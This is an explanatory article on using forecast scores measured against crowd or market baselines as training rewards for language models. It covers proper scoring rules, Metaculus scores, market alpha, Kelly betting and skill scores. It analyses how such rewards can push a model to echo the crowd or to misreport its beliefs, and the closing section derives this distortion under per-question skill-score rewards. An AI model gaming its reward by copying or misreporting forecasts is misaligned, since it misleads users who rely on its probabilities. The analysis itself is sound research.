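# Scoring AI forecasts relative to crowd or market baselines as a reward

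## Forecast scores, crowd forecasts and training by reward

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely an event is, such as a 30% chance that Russia and Ukraine sign a ceasefire before March. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now produce such forecasts for elections, wars and inflation figures, and developers can use rewards to train them to forecast better. Once the outcome is known, a formula scores the model's forecast against it, and training adjusts the model to increase that score, which serves as the reward.

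Some scoring formulas use only the forecast and the outcome. Others also use a reference forecast, such as a flat 50%, the median of a crowd of human forecasters or a prediction market price, and reward the model for doing better than that reference. The comparison is appealing because questions differ so much in difficulty. But if the model can see the crowd forecast, the easiest way to avoid scoring worse than the crowd is to repeat its forecast. The question is whether a reward relative to the crowd teaches a model to forecast or to echo, which means reporting the visible crowd forecast, or something close to it, without adding information.

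### Scoring a probability

Take a question that resolves Yes or No. Write y = 1 if the event happens and y = 0 if it doesn't, p for the probability that the forecaster reports, and b for the reference forecast. Write q for the forecaster's belief, the probability it would give if it reported honestly on everything it has seen. (For a language model "belief" is shorthand. The mathematics works whether or not models believe things.)

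The Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in the *Monthly Weather Review* in 1950, is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. Lower is better, so anyone who needs a quantity to maximise uses the negative. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. An 80% forecast has a log score of −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it doesn't. The best possible log score is zero, and the score falls without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome nears zero.

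A simpler rule would award the forecaster the probability it gave to the correct answer. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a help page from an online forecasting platform, shows the problem with this rule using a forecast of whether a fair die will show a six. The true probability is one in six, about 17%. Under the simple rule, a forecaster who honestly reports 17% averages 0.72 points per roll, while one who reports 5% averages 0.80. The average keeps rising until the report reaches 0%, so the rule rewards forecasters for saying a six is impossible. Under the log score, the honest 17% averages −0.45, which beats −0.54 for a report of 5% and about −0.5 for a report of 30%.

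A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, a paper on training language models to research and forecast events, use the strict version for questions with any number of possible answers. For the Brier score on a yes/no question the proof takes one line. A forecaster with belief q expects to lose (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, so

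expected loss = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) doesn't depend on p, so the forecaster's report can't change it. The other term, (p − q)², is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so reporting p while believing q raises the expected loss by exactly (p − q)². On the die question, reporting 5% adds about 0.014 to an unavoidable 0.139. The expected log score, q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), is likewise highest only at p = q.

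People want reference forecasts because the unavoidable part of the expected Brier score, q(1 − q), varies from question to question. It is 0.25 for a coin flip and about 0.02 for an event with a 2% chance. An honest forecaster who knows the true probabilities will therefore get a far worse raw Brier score on coin flips than a mediocre forecaster will on long shots.

The two scores diverge at extreme probabilities. Moving from 99% to 99.9% gains a forecaster 0.009 on the log score if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it doesn't. Metaculus limits reports on binary questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%, and people who train models usually add a similar floor. Ye and colleagues point out that the log score is no longer exactly proper with this floor. If the formula treats everything below 0.1% as 0.1%, reports of 0.01% and 0.1% earn the same score, so the forecaster has no incentive to report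 the one it believes.

The way scores are averaged over time can also make a proper scoring rule reward dishonest forecasts. Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the whole time that a question is open. The question "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" can resolve early only as Yes. If the average covered only the days before resolution, a forecaster could gain by forecasting nearly 100% at first and lowering the forecast later. Metaculus therefore gives a score of zero to the days between an early resolution and the scheduled close, and counts those days in the average. This removes the incentive without changing the scoring formula.

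### Where crowd forecasts come from

The crowd forecast on Metaculus is the Community Prediction, a median of users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. It includes only each person's latest forecast and excludes bots by default. In Metaculus's example, Alex forecasts 80% and Bailey 60%, so the Community Prediction is 70%. When Cedar forecasts 20% the next day, it moves to 60%. A plain average would have dropped to 53% because, unlike a median, it depends on how extreme an outlier is.

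A prediction market produces a probability through trading. A contract typically pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 62 cents corresponds to a forecast of roughly 62%. People buy when they think the event is more likely than the price implies and sell when they think it is less likely, and their trades move the price.

Crowd and market forecasts are both hard to beat. Individual forecasters have different information and biases, so many of their errors cancel in a median unless the whole group leans the same way. The crowd also updates more often than any one member. In a market, a trader who knows something that the price doesn't yet reflect can profit by trading on it, which pushes the price toward what the trader knows. For questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus's Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.108. A more elaborate Metaculus aggregate,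 which weighted each user and corrected their calibration, scored only slightly better, at 0.107.

A larger crowd doesn't necessarily forecast better, though. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared teams of AI forecasting bots with ten professional forecasters on Metaculus. A team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). A team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind.

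Some forecasters seem to beat markets, but two reported cases are not good evidence that a model can beat the price in general. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the AI firm FutureSearch had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio at Kalshi, a prediction market, by betting where its model disagreed with the price. That result covers only one summer. A developer at another firm, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94m there in seven months. That is the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and with enough traders somebody will have a record like that by luck.

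### Training by reward

A language model samples its answer one fragment of text at a time, so it can answer the same question in many ways. Each sampled attempt, ending in a reported probability, is called a rollout. In reinforcement learning, which trains a model by reward, developers have the model attempt a question several times, score each rollout against the outcome once the event has resolved, and adjust the model to make higher-scoring rollouts more likely. They repeat this for thousands of questions.

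Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, did this with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 questions built from news events. To avoid waiting months for outcomes, they used events that had already resolved and showed the model only what a forecaster could have known beforehand. One question asked whether the Trump administration would suspend or end its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before 1 March 2026. The model got news up to 15 January, and a separate resolver determined the answer from later articles. The model produced eight rollouts per question, and the update favoured those that scored above their group's average. *FutureWorld* (2026) uses a similar method on live questions. Its reward is the negative Brier score, and a rollout that doesn't end in a valid probability gets −1, the lowest possible value.

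Turtel and colleagues tested their model on 965 questions they had kept out of training. Training on the Brier reward improved its Brier score from 0.186 to 0.165. In the training questions, 27% resolved Yes, and a forecaster who answered 27% to every test question would have scored 0.204. So the untrained model was already 0.018 better than this fixed guess, and training roughly doubled that margin.

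Luck in how events turn out slows this training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, where the right forecast is 50%. Suppose one rollout forecasts 50% and another 80%. If the coin lands heads, the 80% rollout loses 0.04 and the 50% rollout loses 0.25, so the update pushes the model toward the wrong answer. If it lands tails, the 80% rollout loses 0.64. Its average loss is 0.34, against 0.25 for the 50% rollout, so the correct forecast does better over many questions, but half of the individual updates push the model the wrong way. In the same paper's experiments, using the true underlying probability as the target gave a result about four standard deviations better. The true probability of a real event is unknown, which is part of the appeal of using a crowd forecast to reduce the noise.

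Every strictly proper scoring rule gives the best expected score for reporting the probability you believe, but training on different rules produces different models. Turtel and colleagues compared five such rules. The model trained on the log score had the best calibration, meaning its probabilities most closely matched how often events happened. The model trained on the Brier score was better at ranking events that happened above events that didn't. Most of these comparisons rest on a single training run, and when the researchers repeated the log and Brier runs with three random seeds, the small differences in overall score varied from seed to seed.

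### Three uses of the word "baseline"

The word "baseline" can confuse people who read both forecasting and machine learning research. Forecasters often use it for a reference forecast, the probability b with which they compare a report, such as 50%, the historical frequency, the crowd median or the market price.

Metaculus's Baseline score is the log score rescaled so that giving every answer the same probability earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 100.

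In reinforcement learning, a baseline is an amount that the trainer subtracts from each reward to reduce noise. When Turtel and colleagues call the group average a "state-specific baseline", they mean the average reward of the model's eight rollouts on that question, which doesn't involve an outside forecaster. A rollout can therefore beat this baseline and still do much worse than the crowd. Suppose the crowd forecasts 90%, two rollouts forecast 10% and 20%, and the event happens. The 20% rollout has a squared error of 0.64, which is better than the pair's average of 0.725, so the update makes that rollout more likely, even though the crowd's squared error is only 0.01.

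### Honest about what?

Under a proper score, a forecaster expects to score best by reporting an honest probability given what it has seen, but the score doesn't specify what information it should look at. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a forecast as the probability of Yes given an information set, which is everything available before the moment of decision. The honest forecast therefore depends on the information set.

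Ye and colleagues prove that, as long as no news of the outcome leaks in, a model's expected shortfall from the ideal forecast is the sum of an information gap and a reporting gap. Suppose a model sees only a market price of 70% and honestly reports 70%, but the news would have supported 90% on half of such questions and 50% on the other half. The model then loses an extra 0.2² = 0.04 per question compared with an honest forecaster who reads the news. This is the information gap, and it can be large even when the model is entirely honest. If a model reads the news, has grounds for 90% and reports 80%, it loses an extra 0.1² = 0.01, which is the reporting gap.

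If the developer hands the model a fixed packet of articles, reward can close only the reporting gap. Ye and colleagues let the model search for its own evidence, so reward could also improve its choice of evidence. Their best version of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, lowered its Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, where spreading probability evenly over the answers scores 0.771. (These scores look high because this version of the Brier score adds up the squared errors over all the answers, so a 50% forecast on a yes/no question scores 0.5 instead of 0.25.) They also had the trained and untrained models forecast from each other's evidence, and found that both searching and reporting had improved.

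But the theorem applies to any kind of evidence, including crowd forecasts, which are easy to get and usually very good. A model that looks up the market price and repeats it closes much of its information gap, reports honestly and earns its reward, but gives its user no information they couldn't have read off the market.

This worry already applies to claims about how good the models are. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* put the best systems level with superforecasters, the people with the strongest forecasting records, on the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that an AI anchored to market trackers "will move when the market moves", and recalls an episode in which superforecasters barely changed their forecasts without an actual signal from the Federal Reserve and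 turned out to be right. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer, and one episode is weak evidence. The objection also applies only to a model that relies on the market price, and one can check whether a model does.

A proper score doesn't stop forecasters from copying the crowd, so platforms and researchers have so far dealt with copying by controlling what forecasters can see. Metaculus concedes that a user could get decent scores by always copying the Community Prediction, so it hides it for a significant period at the start of many tournament questions. It sometimes makes that period count for half or even all of a forecaster's coverage, which measures how long they had a forecast standing. The training environment *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), which supplied the Polymarket questions for Ye and colleagues, withholds both the outcomes and the market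 probabilities from the forecasting agent.

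## Subtracting the reference forecast's score

A raw score depends on the questions as well as the forecaster. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports a Brier score of 0.135 for OpenAI's model o3, where lower is better. Earlier studies found scores of 0.149 for a human crowd and 0.121 for members of the public. Each study used its own questions, so we can't tell from these scores whether o3 forecasts better than people do.

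The difficulty of a single question also changes over time. In *Forecast-Dojo*, the market's average Brier score (the sum of squared errors over all the answers) was 0.597 in the first third of an event's forecast dates and 0.438 in the last third. A model that forecast only at the end would look much better than an equally skilled model that forecast only at the start.

The usual remedy is to score the reference forecast on the same question and subtract. If S(p, y) is a score for which higher is better, the score difference is

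D = S(p, y) − S(b, y).

For the Brier score, where lower is better, the difference becomes (b − y)² − (p − y)², which is positive when the forecaster was closer to the outcome than the reference was. In the earlier example, an honest forecaster of coin flips averages 0.25 and an honest forecaster of long shots averages 0.02. If the reference forecast also equals the true probability, both get a difference of zero, which is fairer because neither improved on the reference.

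### Why the subtraction doesn't change the best report

Subtracting something from a proper score leaves it proper as long as the subtracted amount doesn't depend on the report. The amount can depend on anything else, including the outcome. Call it R₁ if the event happens and R₀ if it doesn't. A forecaster with belief q who reports p expects

q[S(p, 1) − R₁] + (1 − q)[S(p, 0) − R₀] = [qS(p, 1) + (1 − q)S(p, 0)] − [qR₁ + (1 − q)R₀].

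The first bracket is the expected score without any subtraction. The second bracket doesn't contain p, so it shifts the expected score of every report by the same amount. The best report therefore doesn't change, and if S is strictly proper, the difference is too.

The forecaster doesn't need to know R₁ and R₀ when reporting, and they can come from people who know far more about the question. The proof still holds if the whole difference is multiplied by a fixed positive number, so a platform can choose its units. But the proof fails if p affects the subtracted amount, as it would if the model's own report moved the market price.

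### Metaculus's three differences

The simplest reference forecast gives every answer the same probability. Metaculus's Baseline score for a yes/no question is

Baseline = 100 × (log₂ P + 1),

where P is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The "+ 1" is the subtraction, because log₂ of 50% is −1. An 80% forecast scores 100 × (−0.32 + 1) = +68 if the event happens. If it doesn't, P is 20% and the score is 100 × (−2.32 + 1) = −132. Someone who believes 80% therefore expects 0.8 × 68 − 0.2 × 132 = +28. Metaculus works out the alternatives: reporting 90% lowers the expected score to +21, and reporting 99% lowers it to −34. For a question with N possible answers, the reference is 1/N and the formula divides by ln N instead of ln 2, so that a perfect forecast still earns 100.

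The Baseline score does little to adjust for question difficulty. It subtracts the same amount from the log score on every yes/no question, so it ranks forecasts exactly as the raw score does. An honest forecaster who knows the true probabilities expects 0 on a coin flip and +86 on an event with a 2% chance. The Baseline Accuracy leaderboard adds these scores up over questions, so forecasters can do well on it by copying the Community Prediction, as Metaculus acknowledges, because the crowd easily beats the 50% reference.

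The Peer score replaces the flat 50% with other people. It is the forecaster's log score minus the average log score of everyone else on the question, times 100:

Peer = 100 × (ln P − average of ln Pᵢ over the other forecasters).

An average of logarithms is the logarithm of a geometric mean, so the Peer score also equals 100 × ln(P / G), where G is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the others gave to the outcome. The others' forecasts are a good guide to how hard a question is. If the others do badly on it, G is small and a mediocre forecast earns a decent score.

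Peer scores on a question always sum to zero, because each forecaster's score is the average of their differences with everyone else, and each pair's difference counts once with a plus and once with a minus. For example, if Alex, Bailey and Cedar forecast 80%, 60% and 20% and the event happens, their Peer scores are +83.7, +40.5 and −124.2.

But the Community Prediction usually has a positive Peer score. It is a median of the participants' forecasts, not a participant itself, so it isn't included in the scores that must sum to zero. In the example it is 60%, and against the three forecasters it scores +27 if the event happens and exactly 0 if it doesn't. Metaculus attributes the usually positive score partly to the accuracy of aggregates, discussed earlier, and partly to the median usually being higher than the geometric mean, because one very low probability lowers a geometric mean sharply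 but barely affects a median.

The Metaculus aggregate usually scores above zero, but it can score below zero because it is a median. With forecasts of 10%, 10% and 90%, the median of 10% scores −73 if the event happens and +73 if it doesn't. A plain average of the forecasts could never score below zero, because the logarithm of an average is always at least the average of the logarithms.

The older Relative score compares a forecast with the crowd's median directly:

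Relative = log₂ P − log₂ M,

where M is the probability that the median of the other forecasts gave to the outcome. The details have varied. In a 2022 update, Metaculus (2022) switched its tournament leaderboards to natural logarithms, so an 80% forecast against a median of 40% scored ln 2 = 0.69 when the event happened. The worked example in that update also includes the forecaster's own number in the median, which means the report can move the reference. The current help page specifies the median of all other predictions, which satisfies the theorem.

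The same update describes a bot that copies the median whenever it is visible, which gives it a Relative score of zero every day on every question. Metaculus writes that the Community Prediction was so hard to beat that most forecasters had negative Relative scores, and that many found this demoralising and took less part in tournaments. The Peer score guarantees an average of zero across forecasters, and many users have positive averages. It also lets Metaculus improve the formula behind the Community Prediction without changing everyone's scores.

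*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) suggests approximating the Peer score by using the crowd estimate as the reference. This would be a stricter test than the Peer score itself, because it would lower each score by roughly the crowd estimate's own Peer score, which is usually positive. *FutureSim* (2026), a simulation in which AI agents forecast replayed world events, also scores agents relative to their peers, but it uses the Brier score. Its prompt tells each agent that it is competing against the others and must be more accurate than the group average to earn a positive score.

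### Should a forecaster answer at all?

The theorem covers what to report, but forecasters often also choose whether to report. Metaculus gives a score of zero for the time before someone's first forecast. The raw log score for a yes/no question is never above zero, so under that score nobody could do better than by not forecasting. After the subtraction, zero is the score the reference forecast would get, so anyone who expects to beat the reference has an incentive to forecast, and to do so early.

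Averaging the scores across questions brings the problem back. The Peer Accuracy leaderboard ranks people by their average Peer score, so a forecaster who averages +20 lowers their average by answering a question on which they expect +5. Metaculus acknowledges that this could discourage strategic users from answering some questions. It also found that a simple ranking by average put people at the top who had been very lucky on fewer than five questions. It now brings anyone with fewer than 40 questions up to 40 by adding imaginary questions that score zero.

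### Differences from the market

The market version of the score difference uses the price as the reference. *Forecast-Dojo* calls its log version Information-α:

α = ln P − ln P_market,

where both probabilities are for the outcome that happened, and the formula raises anything below 0.001 to 0.001. The researchers tested 12 models on 230 events in three settings, and all 12 had negative averages in all three. The best result was −0.104, from GPT-5.6 Sol with research tools and a notebook that it carried from one forecast date to the next. Since e^−0.104 is about 0.90, that model typically gave the actual outcome about 10% less probability than the market did. Without tools it averaged −0.422, or about 34% less. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because traders could use information that wasn't in the news archive.

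Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, use the Brier version and call it Alpha:

Alpha = average of (m − a)² − (p − a)²,

where m is the market's probability at the deadline for submitting a forecast and a is the outcome. In this notation they are b and y. On 126 Polymarket questions that they collected between 31 August and 5 September 2026, the market had a Brier score of 0.134 and their best model had 0.147, which gave it an Alpha of −0.012 after rounding. GPT-5.5 had −0.071. They use Alpha only as a measurement. Their training reward comes from another model, which grades the forecaster's research and reasoning without knowing the outcome.

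When all models answer the same questions, as in that comparison, Alpha ranks them in the same order as the Brier score, because it subtracts 0.134 from every model's score. The subtraction matters when models answer different questions, or the same questions on different dates.

A good model's Alpha will also be small. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark that scores forecasting agents against market prices, explains this with a standard way of splitting the Brier score into three parts. Reliability measures miscalibration. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. The remaining part depends only on how often events in the question set happen, so it is the same for the agent and the market and cancels in the subtraction. If the market is well calibrated, this leaves

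Alpha ≈ the agent's resolution − the market's resolution − the agent's miscalibration.

Active markets already have high resolution, so the paper expects an Alpha of only about 0.01 to 0.03 over such a market.

Measuring something that small takes many questions. Suppose the market price is 50% and the model correctly forecasts 60%. The model gains 0.09 if the event happens and loses 0.11 if it doesn't, for an average gain of 0.01. The standard deviation is nearly ten times that, so it takes almost 400 independent questions like this for the average gain to be two standard errors above zero. On 126 questions, a deficit of 0.012 could easily be due to chance if the model's forecasts typically differ from the price by ten points.

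### One set of forecasts under every score

The table shows the scores for four forecasts of the same question. Alex, Bailey and Cedar again report 80%, 60% and 20%. Dana looks up the market price, 70%, and reports it. Each cell gives the score if the event happens, followed by the score if it doesn't.

| Forecast | Baseline | Peer | Relative | Information-α | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex, 80% | +67.8 / −132.2 | +60.3 / −82.8 | +0.42 / −1.00 | +0.13 / −0.41 | +0.05 / −0.15 |
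| Bailey, 60% | +26.3 / −32.2 | +21.9 / +9.6 | −0.22 / +0.42 | −0.15 / +0.29 | −0.07 / +0.13 |
| Cedar, 20% | −132.2 / +67.8 | −124.6 / +102.0 | −1.81 / +1.42 | −1.25 / +0.98 | −0.55 / +0.45 |
| Dana, 70% (copy of the price) | +48.5 / −73.7 | +42.4 / −28.8 | +0.22 / −0.42 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

All five scores rank the four forecasters in the same order for a given outcome. If the event happens, Alex comes first, then Dana, Bailey and Cedar. But the scores have different zero points, so when the event happens, Bailey's 60% forecast scores above zero under the Baseline and Peer scores and below zero under the other three.

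In the table, Dana copies the market price and so scores zero relative to the market. But if the market's 70% is correct, Dana's expected Peer score is about +21, because the other three forecasters are on average worse than the market. Scoring a model against a weak crowd therefore rewards it for copying a better forecast.

### What the difference is worth on average

The expected Brier loss of a report p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), as shown earlier, and the same formula with b in place of p gives the expected loss of the reference forecast. Subtracting one from the other cancels q(1 − q), the part that depends on the question's difficulty:

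expected Brier difference = (q − b)² − (q − p)².

An honest forecaster reports p = q and expects a reward of (q − b)², which is never negative. Someone who copies the reference always gets zero because the two scores are identical. If the price is 60% and the forecaster believes 80%, an honest report has an expected reward of 0.04, and reporting 70% or 90% has an expected reward of 0.03. Reporting 100%, an exaggeration of 20 points, has an expected reward of zero, the same as copying the price.

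The guarantee of at least zero applies only to the score a forecaster expects given its own beliefs. To get the actual average score, replace q with the frequency at which such events occur. Suppose the price is 70% and a model reports its true belief of 90%, but events like this happen 75% of the time. Its average score is (0.75 − 0.7)² − (0.75 − 0.9)² = −0.02 per question. So the negative scores in *Forecast-Dojo* are not evidence that the models misreported their beliefs.

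In this example, the model would gain 0.02 per question by repeating the market price instead of giving its own forecast. It would gain the same under the plain Brier score, where its expected loss would fall from 0.21 to 0.19. As the theorem implies, subtracting the market's score doesn't change the incentive to copy. It only makes copying easy to recognise, because a copied forecast scores zero.

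But the model can do better than copy the price. If it is given the price and its error rate on past questions where it disagreed with the market, its honest forecast should be near 75%. The reward for reporting 75% would be only 0.0025 per question, even though working out how far to move from a nearly correct price is the difficult part of the job.

The log score works the same way. An honest forecaster expects a log difference of

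q ln(q/b) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − b)),

a quantity that statisticians call the relative entropy of q with respect to b. It is zero when q = b and positive otherwise. With a price of 60% and a belief of 80% it is about 0.09.

### The score difference as a bettor's profit

The log difference is also the log of the factor by which a bettor's money grows. Suppose that on a market, a contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs 60 cents, and one that pays $1 if it doesn't costs 40 cents. A bettor with $100 thinks the event is 80% likely, so they spend $80 on the first contract and $20 on the second. They end up with 80/0.6 = $133 if the event happens and 20/0.4 = $50 if it doesn't.

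In general, a bettor who divides their wealth according to p multiplies it by p/b if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − b) if it doesn't. The logarithm of that factor, ln P − ln P_market, is Information-α. The two contracts partly cancel, so spending $50 on the first contract and keeping the other $50 in cash gives the same result. Someone who copies the price ends up with $100 either way, the same as not betting.

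Each bet multiplies the bettor's wealth, so the logarithms add up over a series of bets, and the total Information-α is the logarithm of final wealth divided by starting wealth. To grow their money as fast as possible in the long run, a bettor should maximise the expected log difference, which means dividing the money according to their true belief, because the log score is proper. A bettor who followed GPT-5.6 Sol's best forecasts in *Forecast-Dojo* at the recorded prices, with no fees and one bet after another, would have about 35% of their money left after ten average bets.

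This rule comes from *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956). Kelly considered a gambler who receives tips about chance events over a communication channel and can bet at fair odds, meaning odds that match the events' probabilities. He showed that the maximum growth rate of the gambler's capital equals the rate at which the channel transmits information, then extended the result to arbitrary odds.

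In the earlier example, the market price is 70%, and the news supports 90% on half of the questions and 50% on the other half. Reading the news improves the Brier score by 0.04 per question and the log score by about 0.10. By his result, a bettor who read the news could therefore increase their money by roughly 11% per bet, while one who only looked up the price would make nothing. Metaculus (2022) describes its original tournament scores as built on the Kelly betting rule.

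A market can also pay its traders score differences directly. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, starts from the weaknesses of the two usual ways of getting forecasts out of people. An ordinary betting market works badly when few people want to trade, because a trader needs somebody on the other side. A scoring rule works with a single forecaster, but if many people report, someone has to decide how to combine their different answers. Hanson's market scoring rule keeps one public forecast that anybody can change. As *An Axiomatic Study of Scoring Rule Markets* (2017) sets out, traders arrive one at a time, and a trader who moves the forecast from pₜ₋₁ to pₜ eventually receives

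S(pₜ, y) − S(pₜ₋₁, y).

Each trader's reference forecast is the one the previous trader left. Suppose the forecast opens at 50%, payments in dollars are 100 times the difference in natural log scores, and the event happens. A trader who moved the forecast from 50% to 60% receives $18.23, and the next trader, who moved it from 60% to 80%, receives $28.77. A third trader who then lowered it to 70% would owe $13.35.

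In the sum of these payments, the scores of all the intermediate forecasts cancel, so the sponsor who runs the market pays only the final forecast's score minus the opening forecast's score. If the opening forecast is 50%, that is at most 100 × ln 2 = $69.31, however many people trade. Someone who copies the current forecast receives nothing.

A trader who reports once cannot change the previous forecast, so the theorem applies and reporting honestly is best. A trader who can report again later might do better by first moving the forecast the wrong way and then profiting from correcting the errors of the traders it misled.

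## Dividing by the reference forecast's error

The score difference counts a gain of 0.01 as the same achievement on every question. On coin flips, where a reference forecast of 50% has a Brier score of 0.25, that gain removes 4% of the error. On questions where the reference already scores 0.02, it removes half. To measure a gain in proportion to the error there was to remove, forecasters divide by the reference's error instead of subtracting it. The skill score is

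skill = 1 − B / B_ref,

where B is the forecaster's average Brier score over a set of questions and B_ref is the reference forecast's average on the same questions. A perfect forecaster gets 1, or 100%. One who only matches the reference gets 0, and one who does worse gets a negative number. If B is 0.15 and B_ref is 0.20, the skill score is 25%. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, describes this as the gain over the reference as a proportion of the gain from forecasting the outcome perfectly.

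Unlike the score difference, the skill score lets a forecaster raise its expected score by reporting something other than its belief. This weakens its appeal as a training reward, which comes from having the same meaning on easy and hard questions.

### From rain forecasts to company filings

Atmospheric scientists introduced skill scores because the weather is easier to predict in some places and seasons than in others, as Gneiting and Raftery (2005) explain in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. The usual reference forecast is climatology, the long-run frequency of the event. For the maximum temperature in Seattle on 4 July, it might be a smoothed version of the city's past readings for that date. Another common reference is persistence, the forecast that tomorrow will be like today.

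Researchers now apply the same formula to language models. In *Foresight Learning for SEC Risk Prediction*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used the reports that American public companies must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which list risks but rarely give their likelihood. They had a language model turn these risks into yes/no questions, such as whether Ceva would announce a new or larger share repurchase programme by 30 June 2025, and find the answers in later filings. They trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, on 5,609 such questions and tested it on 500 later ones.

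The reference forecast gave every question the same probability, 32.9%, the share of training questions that resolved Yes. On the test questions, its Brier score was 0.2238 and the trained model's was 0.1979, so the trained model's skill score was 1 − 0.1979/0.2238 = 11.6%. GPT-5 scored 11.3%, too small a difference to rank the two models on 500 questions. The untrained Qwen model scored −6.4%, worse than the constant forecast. The training reward was the negative Brier score, so training did not reward exploiting the skill score's weakness.

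*ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment that replays several weeks of real news to AI agents. In one task, an agent maintains forecasts on 60 Polymarket questions over 31 days without seeing market prices. The researchers compute a skill score over the 35 questions that resolved in that time, using the share that resolved Yes (20%) as the reference forecast.

That 20% is a demanding reference because nobody could have known it in advance. Among forecasts that give every question the same probability, the one equal to the share that resolved Yes gets the best Brier score. An agent with positive skill in *ReLiveGym* has therefore beaten every constant forecast. In the test on company filings, the choice between the training and test shares hardly mattered, because 32.9% of training questions and 33.8% of test questions resolved Yes.

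### What a score of zero means

An agent in *ReLiveGym* that answered 50% to everything would have a skill score of −0.56, while one that answered 20% to everything would have a score of 0. Neither agent uses any information about individual questions. Meteorologists call a score equitable if it gives all such uninformed forecasts the same expected value, and several have tried to modify the Brier skill score to make it equitable.

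*Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (Jolliffe and Stephenson, 2008) proves that no proper score that averages over questions can be equitable. If it rains on 30% of days, a strictly proper score must give a better long-run average to a forecaster who always says 30% than to one who always says 10%, because 30% is the honest report for someone who knows only the frequency. An equitable score would give both forecasters the same average.

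A skill score of zero is meaningful only in relation to its reference forecast. Jolliffe and Stephenson note that a forecasting system can have negative skill against climatology and positive skill against random probabilities. They think propriety matters more than equitability, and suggest either asking whether a system beats the best possible uninformed forecast or dropping the word "skill" and comparing the scores directly.

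### Murphy's result on hedging

In *Hedging and Skill Scores for Probability Forecasts* (1973), Murphy showed that two skill scores based on the Brier score are improper. They therefore encourage what meteorologists call "hedging", which is reporting a probability other than one's belief to get a better expected score. His preliminary calculations suggested that the individual skill score, which is computed for one forecast at a time, may encourage considerable hedging. The collective skill score, which is computed over K forecasts, generally encourages only a modest amount. That amount shrinks as K grows, and with 100 or more forecasts the score is approximately strictly proper.

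Skill scores based on other scoring rules can have the same flaw. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. Like Jolliffe and Stephenson, they reject the meteorologist Mason's claim that the Brier skill score is proper.

Dividing by B_ref is a problem because B_ref depends on the question's outcome, so the outcome affects how heavily the forecaster's error counts.

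### The distortion on a single question

Reinforcement learning normally gives each rollout its own reward, so a developer who wanted a skill score as a reward would probably compute it question by question:

reward = 1 − (p − y)² / (b − y)².

Suppose the crowd forecasts 80%. If the event happens, the crowd's squared error is 0.04, and dividing by it multiplies the model's squared error by 25. If the event doesn't happen, the crowd's squared error is 0.64, and dividing by it multiplies the model's squared error by about 1.6. The same error is therefore penalized 16 times as heavily when the event happens, so the model can lower its expected penalty by forecasting a higher probability than it believes.

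To find out how far, take a model with belief q. Its expected loss, leaving out the constant 1, is

q(1 − p)² / (1 − b)² + (1 − q)p² / b².

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

q(1 − p) / (1 − b)² = (1 − q)p / b²,

and rearranging gives

p / (1 − p) = [q / (1 − q)] × [b / (1 − b)]².

The odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p), so 80% corresponds to odds of 4. The best report has odds equal to the belief's odds times the square of the reference's odds. When the crowd says 80%, the model should multiply the odds of its belief by 16. If it believes 50%, it should report 16/17, or about 94%. If it agrees with the crowd at 80%, it should report 64/65, or about 98.5%.

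This table gives the best report for several beliefs and reference forecasts.

| Reference forecast | Best report if belief is 20% | Best report if belief is 50% | Best report if belief is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 3% | 12% | 35% |
| 50% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 60% | 36% | 69% | 90% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 98.5% |

The model does best by reporting the probability it believes only when the reference is 50%, because the reference's squared error is then 0.25 whichever outcome occurs. Any other reference pushes the model's forecast towards the outcome the reference favours.

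The model in the bottom left of the table believes the probability is 20%, while the crowd says 80%. It expects the highest score if it repeats the crowd's 80%, which earns zero. An honest 20% would earn −15 if the event happens and +0.94 if it doesn't, an average of −2.25 given the model's belief. In general, a model whose belief is 1 − b does best by copying the crowd's forecast b. When b is above 50%, a model with any belief above 1 − b does best by reporting a probability higher than b.

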